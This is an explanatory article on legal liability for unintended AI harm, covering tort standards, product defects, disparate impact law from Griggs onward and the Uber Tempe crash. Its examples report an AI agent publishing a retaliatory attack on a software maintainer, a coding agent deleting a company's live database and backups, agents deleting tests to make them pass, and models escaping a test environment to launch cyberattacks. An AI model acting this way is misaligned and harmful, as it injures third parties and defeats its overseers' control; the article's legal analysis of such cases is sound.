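# Who answers for harmful AI behavior that nobody intended

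## How the law treats harm that nobody intended

Liability for unintended AI harm concerns who must answer and pay when an AI system injures someone although no developer, company or user meant it to. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction) published a long attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent's operator, who came forward only anonymously, had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, as Shambaugh relates in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

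Courts have decided few cases about unintended AI harm and work mostly with rules older than computers. The American Law Institute, which summarizes judge-made law in volumes called Restatements, began a project on AI liability in 2024. Mark Geistfeld, one of its leaders, said then that there was not yet enough case law to restate, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The old rules now matter a good deal in the United States. Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers AI agents that act in unintended ways.

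### The standards of liability

Most of these rules belong to tort law, under which an injured person can claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Tort law in the United States is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). What a claimant must prove about the defendant's mind or conduct depends on the standard of liability.

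Intent is the most demanding standard. *Intentional Torts* (2006) gives the third Restatement's definition, under which a person intends a result if they act in order to produce it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. A man who punches a bystander intends the blow because he wants it to land. A man who cuts a building's water main to spite one tenant also intends the neighbors' loss of water, because he knows it will follow.

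A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, like a driver who speeds past a school at closing time after seeing the children. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, requires that the person consciously disregard the risk and depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. As *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) sets out, the driver must actually have been aware of the danger, but the court uses an objective standard to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

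A person is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm, whether or not they were aware of the risk. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the courts recognize. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, which limits AI cases because much of the harm software can cause is financial. A company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, and an article in Lawfare applies this duty to the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

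Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of rubble from someone's dynamite and a hand lost to a neighbor's pet tiger. Courts apply the rule to activities that are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful. The owner of a domestic animal, by contrast, is traditionally liable only if they were at fault or knew the animal was dangerous. The Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, reports that some commentators would draw the same distinction among AI tools, based on how powerful and unpredictable they are.

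Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong. For example, an employer is liable for the injuries when an employee carelessly crashes the company car on company business, but ordinarily not when the employee is on a private errand. American agency law has a similar rule for anyone (the agent) who acts on behalf of someone else (the principal). According to the Restatement passage in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the principal is liable for wrongs within the scope of the agent's actual authority and for wrongs that the principal ratifies, meaning approves afterwards.

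Product liability falls on businesses that make or sell defective goods. A shopper who cuts a hand on a defective peanut jar can recover damages from the seller without proving that the seller was careless. Someone who sells a used car to a neighbor is not in the business of selling cars, so ordinary negligence rules apply, according to Open Casebook's *Products Liability*.

### Defects, causation and foreseeability

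A product can hurt someone without being defective, as when a car in perfect working order crashes into a shop. Under the Restatement, a product can be defective in three ways, which a ladder can illustrate. A ladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable even if everyone took all possible care. A line of ladders that tip over because the base is too narrow has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the ladders not reasonably safe. A sound ladder with no stated weight limit may have a warning defect if a reasonable label would have prevented foreseeable accidents.

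These categories fit AI awkwardly. Every copy of a trained model is the same, so there is seldom one bad unit to compare with the intended design, but the model can still behave in ways its maker never planned. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The classification matters because, as Gabison and Xian explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a maker's care is irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, while courts often judge a design against available alternatives, which is close to a negligence test. They add that software resembles both a product and a service, and a service provider is normally liable only for negligence.

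English law is narrower still on this point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. It is not binding on courts. In its view software on its own is unlikely to count as "goods" under the British product liability statute, according to a summary by a member of its expert group, Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

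Under each of these standards, the claimant must also show that the defendant caused the injury. Courts ask whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's breach or the product's defect. They then ask whether the connection was direct enough to justify liability, which typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The but-for test is hard to meet when nobody can reconstruct why a model produced a given output. Herbosch argues that medical malpractice cases raise the same difficulty, because doctors often cannot tell whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, yet courts have found ways to decide them. English judges may instead accept proof that the defendant "materially contributed" to the damage.

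With AI agents, foreseeability is the greater obstacle. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, but that it should become easier to apply as the risks become common knowledge.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. Nobody could have predicted that one rejected code change would lead to a blog post about Scott Shambaugh. But it is much easier to foresee that an agent like this one might eventually publish something damaging about somebody. It had a public blog and a personality file that described it as a programming "God" and included an instruction not to stand down, and its operator usually replied to its reports of comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator could argue that the same file also included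 an instruction, in cruder words, to behave decently, and contained nothing malicious.

### The parties behind an AI system

The developer is the company that builds and trains an AI model or system. The deployer is the company or person that puts it to use in its own business or affairs. The user gives it instructions or relies on its output, and is often the deployer too. The injured third party may have had no dealings with any of them.

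Real cases involve longer chains of companies. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Anthropic had developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, another company had built the agent, Cursor, around it, PocketOS had deployed the agent, and the cloud company Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model: Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data and let one command erase both without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The car rental firms that depended on the data had made none of these choices.

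Companies in such a chain can divide the cost among themselves by contract. A stranger like Shambaugh has no contract with anyone and must rely on tort. According to Whittaker's summary of the UK statement, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, under the same statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. It is unclear how these two positions apply together to a general-purpose model that runs as an agent.

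Software cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe a duty or pay damages. If the operator of the AI agent that attacked Shambaugh had instead hired a human programmer who wrote the same post, a court could have asked whether the programmer acted within the scope of the job. With an AI agent, there is no second legal person for whose wrong the operator could be liable. According to the UK statement, nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, although an employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses it. Gabison and Xian instead point to the deployer's own carelessness in selecting an agent or supervising it once it is running.

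Some scholars would make AI systems legal persons, like corporations. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan objects that corporations have always acted through human officers whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace, while an AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it. Legal personhood also would not provide money to compensate victims unless someone were required to fund the AI system.

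### How harm arises without an instruction

Herbosch compares a vending machine with a spam filter to explain why nobody fully determines a learning system's behavior in advance. The vending machine delivers a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button, much like a traditional program in which a person writes each rule. A spam filter that learns from examples forms its own rules from whatever statistical correlations improve its output, whether or not they would make sense to a person.

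A scoring model can do harm this way through a proxy, which is data that stands in for something the model isn't given. Suppose a lender deletes sex from its records but keeps the store where each applicant shops most. Nine in ten of one store's customers are women, and in the old records those customers repaid slightly less often. A model trained on the records will lower the scores of that store's customers, about nine in ten of whom will be women. No one at the lender wrote a rule about women or wanted one. American law calls unjustified harm of this kind disparate impact. The lender could have found it by comparing the scores of men and women.

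With agents, the problem more often lies in the goal. Writing down everything an agent should avoid is impractical, as Gabison and Xian observe, so every instruction leaves gaps. Developers also train many agents by rewarding measured success, which reinforces any behavior that raises the measure. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests. Deleting them is an unintended strategy, meaning a way of pursuing an assigned goal that the people who set the goal did not choose and would have rejected. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left their closed test environment, which the company's developers had not anticipated, and carried out cyberattacks, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026).

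Shambaugh similarly reads his own case as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75 percent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 percent, and that a human posed as an AI at 5 percent. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target, but the legal treatment depends heavily on which account is true. If the operator ordered the post, the case is an ordinary one of a person using a tool to harm someone on purpose.

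### Cause, blame and payment

People who ask who is "responsible" for an AI system's behavior may mean who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, or who must pay. The answers can differ. A driver who crashes during a first, unforeseeable seizure has caused the harm, but is not to blame and normally owes nothing. The employer of a careless driver may be blameless and still have to pay. A driver who texts at the wheel but hits nobody has behaved badly but owes no damages.

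Some philosophers argue that no human can fairly be held responsible for certain acts of learning machines. This claim of a "responsibility gap" is mainly about blame. Even if it is correct, legislatures and courts can still decide who pays for the harm, as they did for dynamite. Regulators can also hold a bank's board accountable for everything its AI does, but the Solicitors Journal warns against confusing that supervisory duty with liability to an injured person.

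### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal rules impose liability only if someone had a guilty mind, so a defendant who used AI might escape liability because nobody had one. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, while liability in criminal law, copyright and the law of speech often depends on intention. They propose treating AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks, and judging the people and companies behind them by objective standards of conduct, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking.

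They would do this in two ways. First, where a legal rule requires intent, courts should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a human defendant would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, those who design, maintain and use an AI program should be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Where the law already holds humans to that standard or a stricter one, the same standard should apply to AI, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human with a machine. For example, a company that uses AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe them the highest standard of care.

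Several groups of people could then be held responsible. Those who use an AI program would answer for it much as principals answer for their agents. Those who design, train or supervise it badly would answer for it as the makers of a badly designed product do. Those who host it for others would have to make it reasonably safe against risks a reasonable person would know about.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a chatbot to list a named person's crimes, and it invents some. If the person is a public figure, American law requires proof of "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot has no such state of mind. Ayres and Balkin compare it to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist. They would ask whether the developer chose its training data carefully, tested the model,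 filtered its output and kept it up to date. Under their approach, a warning to users would not excuse a poor design, and a user would have to take reasonable steps to check the list before publishing it.

The proposal is harsher on AI companies than the present law is on newspapers, which are liable to public figures only for actual malice. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the malice rule exists because people who fear lawsuits censor themselves, while a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. They add that the law has never protected listeners' interest in what AI systems produce more than the speaker's own interest. This reply seems incomplete because the people who run the companies do fear lawsuits, and a cautious developer could filter out true statements about politicians along with false ones.

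*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), by contrast, gives more weight to the systems' behavior as evidence. It cites experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and formed their own strategies, and it lists factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. Gervais and Nay do not want AI systems to become legal persons either, so the two papers differ less in practice than their titles suggest, since both would hold a human or an institution liable.

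Ayres and Balkin's scheme relies on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which is its weak point when an AI pursues a strategy nobody intended. Applied to the attack on Shambaugh, it would put the operator's "five to ten word replies" and the model developers' safeguards under scrutiny. The operator had also switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. But suppose the operator had written a mild personality file and read every post, the developers had tested for harassment, and the agent had still found a way to publish the attack. Shambaugh would then recover nothing under a standard of reasonable care, whereas under strict liability somebody would have to pay him.

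## Liability for discriminatory effects without intent, 1971 to 2018

Disparate impact is the oldest developed body of American law that holds an organization responsible for a harmful pattern it did not intend. It dates from 1971 and grew up around employment tests. It falls between negligence and strict liability, because the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless, but the organization can escape liability by showing a good enough reason for what it did.

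Disparate treatment, the other main kind of discrimination claim, requires intent, as when a plant manager refuses to promote Black workers because they are Black. A manager who promotes only people with a high school diploma, in a state where far fewer Black men than white men have one, may have no intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered for the first time whether such a rule could be unlawful even without that intent.

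### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran a generating plant at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, the company openly kept Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. Since 1955, it had required a high school diploma for most of the better jobs. When it ended the racial restriction, it applied the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor.

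On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII (the employment part of the Civil Rights Act) took effect, the company also began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. From September, existing employees without a diploma could transfer if they passed one test of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

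Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The appeals court found no racial purpose behind the requirements, noted that the company applied them to both races alike, and concluded that they were lawful. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers, though it did not dispute the finding about purpose. It even cited, as a sign of good faith, that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school.

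Chief Justice Burger's opinion relies on two facts. First, the requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Second, nobody had shown that the requirements had much to do with the jobs. A vice president testified that the company expected them to improve the general quality of the workforce, but it had done no meaningful study. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do the work well and win promotions without a diploma.

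Burger read Title VII as directed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". In his view, good intentions did not excuse tests that acted as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and did not measure ability to do the job. The employer had to show that each requirement had a "manifest relationship" to the work.

Duke Power had not written the tests, and it pointed out that Title VII expressly allows "professionally developed" ability tests. The Court followed the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under those guidelines, a test maker's claim to expertise was not enough to justify using its test. So an employer that buys a test has to defend it as if the employer had written it, and the same reasoning would apply to hiring software.

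*Griggs* is an imperfect example of unintended harm. The company introduced the tests the day the law took effect, after years of open segregation, and another court might have inferred discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court also framed the question around jobs that the company had long reserved for whites. An employer that uses a scoring model and has no history of discrimination is in a somewhat different position, although the legal test that grew out of *Griggs* does not require a history of segregation.

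### The three steps

Disparate impact cases now proceed in three steps. Congress wrote the burdens of proof for employment cases into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a similar test for housing in 2013. The Supreme Court described HUD's test in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015).

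1. The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will. If something other than the defendant's policy produced the gap, the case ends here.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest that is not itself discriminatory. In employment cases, the requirement must be related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
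3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory effect. In employment cases, the plaintiff must also show that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The burden of proof matters because often nobody knows whether a better practice exists. In the Texas case, the trial judge required the state to prove that no alternative would be less discriminatory, and the state lost because it could not. The appeals court reversed because HUD's rule requires the plaintiff to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

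None of the steps depends on what anyone was thinking, or directly on how much care they took. A company can lose despite being careful if a better practice was available, and it can win despite being careless if its practice turns out to be justified.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and approves 500 from men and 350 from women. The approval rates are 50 percent for men and 35 percent for women, a ratio of 35 / 50 = 0.70.

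Employment law has a rough threshold for such ratios, the "four-fifths rule", which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The lender's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and the lender would have had to approve 50 more women to reach it. By the same measure, the diploma figures in *Griggs* give a ratio of 0.35 and the test figures 0.10. The guideline was written for hiring and promotion, so for a lender it is only a point of comparison.

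Now suppose the lender says that it never considers sex and relies on credit characteristics, such as past repayment and existing debt, which it sums up by rating each applicant's file as strong or weak. Sorting the same applications by rating gives this result:

| Credit file | Men who applied | Men approved | Women who applied | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 700 | 455 (65%) | 400 | 260 (65%) |
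| Weak | 300 | 45 (15%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 350 (35%) |

Men and women with the same rating have the same chance of approval, so the ratio after controlling for credit characteristics is 1.00. The whole gap of 15 percentage points arises because 70 percent of the men have strong files, compared with only 40 percent of the women.

The same overall rates could also come from a different pattern. Suppose the lender approved 300 of 600 women with strong files (50 percent) and 50 of 400 women with weak files (12.5 percent), which still totals 350. Women with strong files would then be approved clearly less often than men with strong files. If the lender had approved women at the men's rates for each type of file, 45 percent would have received loans (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 15 = 45). The difference in files therefore explains 5 points of the gap, and the other 10 must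 come from something else, perhaps a proxy for sex.

The raw and controlled comparisons can disagree because the controlled one shows whether the lender treats similar applicants alike, while the raw one shows how its criteria affect each group as a whole. Controlling for the credit rating makes sense if everyone accepts the rating as a fair criterion, but if the plaintiff is challenging the rating itself, controlling for it assumes that the rating is fair. In *Griggs*, a comparison of Black and white workers with the same schooling would have shown little, since the lower courts found that Duke Power applied its requirements to both races alike. New York investigators later had to decide which comparison to use in their Apple Card inquiry.

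In the case in the table, the women would identify the rating as the practice that causes the gap. The lender would answer that people with weak files default much more often. The women would then need an alternative. Suppose they showed that a rating based on rent payments predicts default just as well, and that the lender would have approved 48 percent of men and 42 percent of women using it. The ratio would rise to 0.875 without increasing the lender's losses, and the women would have a strong case.

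### Credit and housing

Title VII covers only employment, so the lender in this example would face a suit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed that law mainly to stop discrimination against women applying for credit, and later extended it to race, age, religion and other traits. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" these traits but does not explicitly mention effects.

In 1977, Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, stated that the legislative history showed Congress wanted an "effects test", like the one in *Griggs*, to apply when creditors decide who is creditworthy. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from a consumer law group, reproduces the original wording. The official commentary added that a neutral practice could be illegal even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate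 business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The Justice Department and several other agencies endorsed this reading in 1994, and it stayed in the regulation until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it in July 2026. The test was easier to remove because it relied on committee reports and a regulation rather than on explicit words in the statute.

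The Supreme Court did not settle whether disparate impact claims were possible in housing until the Texas case in 2015. Texas distributes federal tax credits to developers who build homes for low-income tenants. The Inclusive Communities Project, a nonprofit that helps low-income families find housing, argued that the state was prolonging segregation by approving too many credits in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. Excluding housing for the elderly, the state approved credits from 1999 to 2008 for 49.7 percent of the proposed homes in areas that were less than 10 percent white, but only 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white.

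The Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. Justice Kennedy's opinion relied largely on the quoted phrase, which he read as referring to results rather than motives. He also noted that nine appeals courts had already accepted such claims when Congress amended the Act in 1988, and that Congress had left the wording alone. He wrote that a discrimination law covers effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. This kind of liability therefore depends on the words of particular statutes, and courts cannot simply extend it to defamation or hacking by an AI agent.

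Kennedy then narrowed the claims he had just allowed. A plaintiff who shows a statistical gap must also point to a policy that caused it. He called this a "robust causality requirement" and wrote that it protects defendants from liability for disparities "they did not create". If federal law had left Texas with little choice about where the credits went, for instance, the suit should fail. A developer's decision about where to put a single building "may not be a policy at all". A scoring model that a lender applies to every applicant clearly is a policy, but a single act by an AI agent, like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, probably isn't.

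Kennedy also seemed doubtful about the suit itself. New housing in a poor city neighborhood may help minority families as much as new housing in a suburb, and he suggested that the plaintiff might only be second-guessing a choice between two reasonable policies.

The federal appeals court that covers Texas read these limits strictly in a later case, which the same nonprofit brought against Dallas-area landlords who refused to accept federal housing vouchers. According to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the court considered the Supreme Court's language stricter than HUD's regulation. It upheld the dismissal of the suit because the facts in the complaint did not establish robust causation. A plaintiff who loses this early usually has had no chance to demand the defendant's internal records. That is a serious obstacle for someone who suspects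 that a scoring model has discriminatory effects, because the company holds most of the evidence about how the model works.

### Models that predict well

Duke Power lost because it had no evidence that its requirements predicted success in the jobs. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (first posted in 2014, published in final form in 2016), argues that a company using a statistical model usually does have such evidence, since the model's purpose is to predict. The paper is about data mining, which means searching large sets of records for patterns and using those patterns to make predictions. Barocas and Selbst expect most of the resulting discrimination to be unintentional.

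*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), a joint statement to the EEOC, describes how a hiring model can have discriminatory effects that nobody intended. An employer first has to define a "good" employee by something measurable, and equally reasonable definitions can affect groups differently. The model then learns from past examples, so if managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges, it may do the same. If the records contain few successful older workers, the model may miss what those workers have in common. The available details may also be too crude, as when an employer relies on the reputation of an applicant's university because finding out more would cost money.

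Some facts are accurate predictors but also proxies for race or another protected trait. Evolv, a company that helped employers predict which workers would quit, found that how far they lived from work was one of the best predictors. Because of residential segregation, that distance can also be closely related to race. Evolv stopped using it, but other companies kept using it.

Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good". The distance measure is accurate because it reflects how people of different races are distributed across a city. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can justify a selection method with data showing that it predicts, or significantly correlates with, important elements of job performance. A model that predicts resignations would probably qualify if staying in the job is important enough to the employer, and the employer would then have a defense even though the disparity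 remained.

Models that are "not good enough" should be easier to challenge, since a corrected version would be a less discriminatory alternative. But Barocas and Selbst doubt that plaintiffs would often succeed. If supervisors have always underrated disabled workers, the performance records contain the same bias, and a model that reproduces it will look accurate in tests. A plaintiff may see the disparity but be unable to identify its source in the model. An employer that bought the software may be unable to improve it, so it is hard to say that the employer "refuses" to use something better. A very strict reading of business necessity would rule out these faulty models, but Barocas and Selbst think it would also "all but halt" data mining in hiring.

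Their argument is most convincing when the records are biased, because more testing against the same records cannot reveal the problem. It is less convincing on the search for alternatives. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues observe in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019) that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it hard for courts to tell whether anyone has discriminated. A model is easier to examine than a human decision-maker in at least one respect, because an expert can remove the distance measure, retrain the model, and see how much accuracy it loses and how far the racial gap shrinks. But the expert needs access to the model and its data, which the plaintiff will not get if the court dismisses the case at the start.

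*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to Barocas and Selbst written as an opinion by the supreme court of the fictional state of Zootopia, is slightly more optimistic than they are about what courts can do about models that predict well but still have a disparate impact. A court could be tougher on such models by asking why the correlations they rely on exist. If people who live far away quit because commuting is expensive, the employer could pay a travel allowance instead of rejecting them. Barocas and Selbst make the related point that employers control some of the conditions that determine who succeeds, including training and how welcoming the workplace is.

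Correcting a discriminatory model can itself create a legal problem. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes a paradox in which a company must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but take them into account to avoid disparate impact. Deleting the trait rarely helps because other data act as proxies for it, so Cofone proposes altering the training data instead. Barocas and Selbst warn that changing a model's results after the fact is legally and politically contentious.

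### Neutral rules and quotas

Critics say that disparate impact law punishes neutral conduct. In his dissent in the Texas case, Justice Thomas argued that Title VII forbids only what an employer does "because of" race or another trait, which in ordinary English means that the trait was the employer's reason. He described *Griggs* as a foundation "made of sand". Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which takes the lending industry's side, objects on more practical grounds that lenders could come under scrutiny without intentional discrimination or a clearly defined violation, which made it harder for them to adopt advanced models.

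Critics also fear that companies will protect themselves with quotas. The lender in the example above could spend years and a lot of money proving that its credit rating is necessary, or it could quietly approve 50 more women to bring the ratio up to 0.80. The second option would be disparate treatment, because the lender would be deciding applications on the basis of sex.

In the Supreme Court's Texas decision, the danger of quotas was one of Kennedy's main reasons for insisting on robust causality. He also wanted courts to give defendants room to explain their policies, and to prefer remedies that remove the offending practice over ones that set racial targets. The doctrine has never required equal results. Burger wrote in *Griggs* that Congress did not tell employers to prefer less qualified applicants because they belonged to a minority. A company may keep a justified requirement, even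 if it produces a large gap between groups, unless someone shows that a less harmful one would work as well.

The best reply to the objection that these claims punish neutral conduct is that a neutral rule can do a lot of harm for no good reason. The diploma rule kept Black workers out of jobs that white workers without diplomas were already doing well. Kennedy added that claims based on effects can expose prejudice that people hide or do not notice in themselves. He also noted that most appeals courts had allowed such claims for decades without dire consequences, and that many large cities supported them even though they could be sued under them.

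Companies face more pressure to adopt quotas when a business need is harder to prove. If courts accept a correlation as proof, a company with a predictive model has little reason to use a quota, but the people it rejects have little protection. Requiring strict necessity protects those people better and gives the lender more reason to approve the extra 50 women. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst described the courts as "all over the map" on how strict to be.

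## The first disputes over autonomous cars and trading programs, 2018 to 2020

Disparate impact claims concern patterns across many decisions, which a company can look for in advance. A single accident or ruinous trade is harder to anticipate. A fatal crash in Arizona and a lawsuit over trading programs in Singapore were early tests of whether such events leave a responsibility gap.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

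Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows.

1. People traditionally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, because they control it.
2. Nobody controls a machine whose behavior they cannot predict.
3. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict its future behavior.
4. So nobody can fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

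Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. He applies the argument to both legal liability and moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the claim as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

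The usual reply is that people choose to put an unpredictable machine to work and can be held responsible for that choice, as they would be for letting a half-trained horse loose at a street fair. This is convincing when the general kind of harm is foreseeable, but weaker when the deployer tested the machine thoroughly and nobody had thought of that kind of harm.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum had argued that people often are accountable for harm done by computers, but that the way organizations build and talk about software hides this. So many people contribute to a system that each can point to someone else, which philosophers call the problem of "many hands". People also get used to excuses, such as treating bugs as inevitable or blaming the computer. If she is right, an apparent gap in accountability may disappear once someone investigates who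 decided what.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

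| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed the object was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, later alternating with unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted the same |
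| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognized an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Whenever the software changed its label for an object, it ignored the object's previous positions, so its calculations repeatedly left out the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for jaywalkers.

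Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If the software could no longer prevent a crash within its braking limit after that second, it would slow the car gently and would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

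Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organization, also found that the standard car would have avoided the collision or slowed down a lot.

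Matthias's argument does not fit this crash well. People at Uber had decided what the software would do when a label changed, how long it would wait before braking, and which safety systems to switch off, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels. They also knew about jaywalkers, because the company trained its safety drivers with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that anyone testing an experimental system on public roads must expect it to fail and provide several layers of protection. Uber later changed the rules for labels, jaywalkers and braking. In the company's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

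### The company and the safety driver

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They found 18 drivers who had broken the ban on using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The company fired nine and retrained the other nine.

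Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

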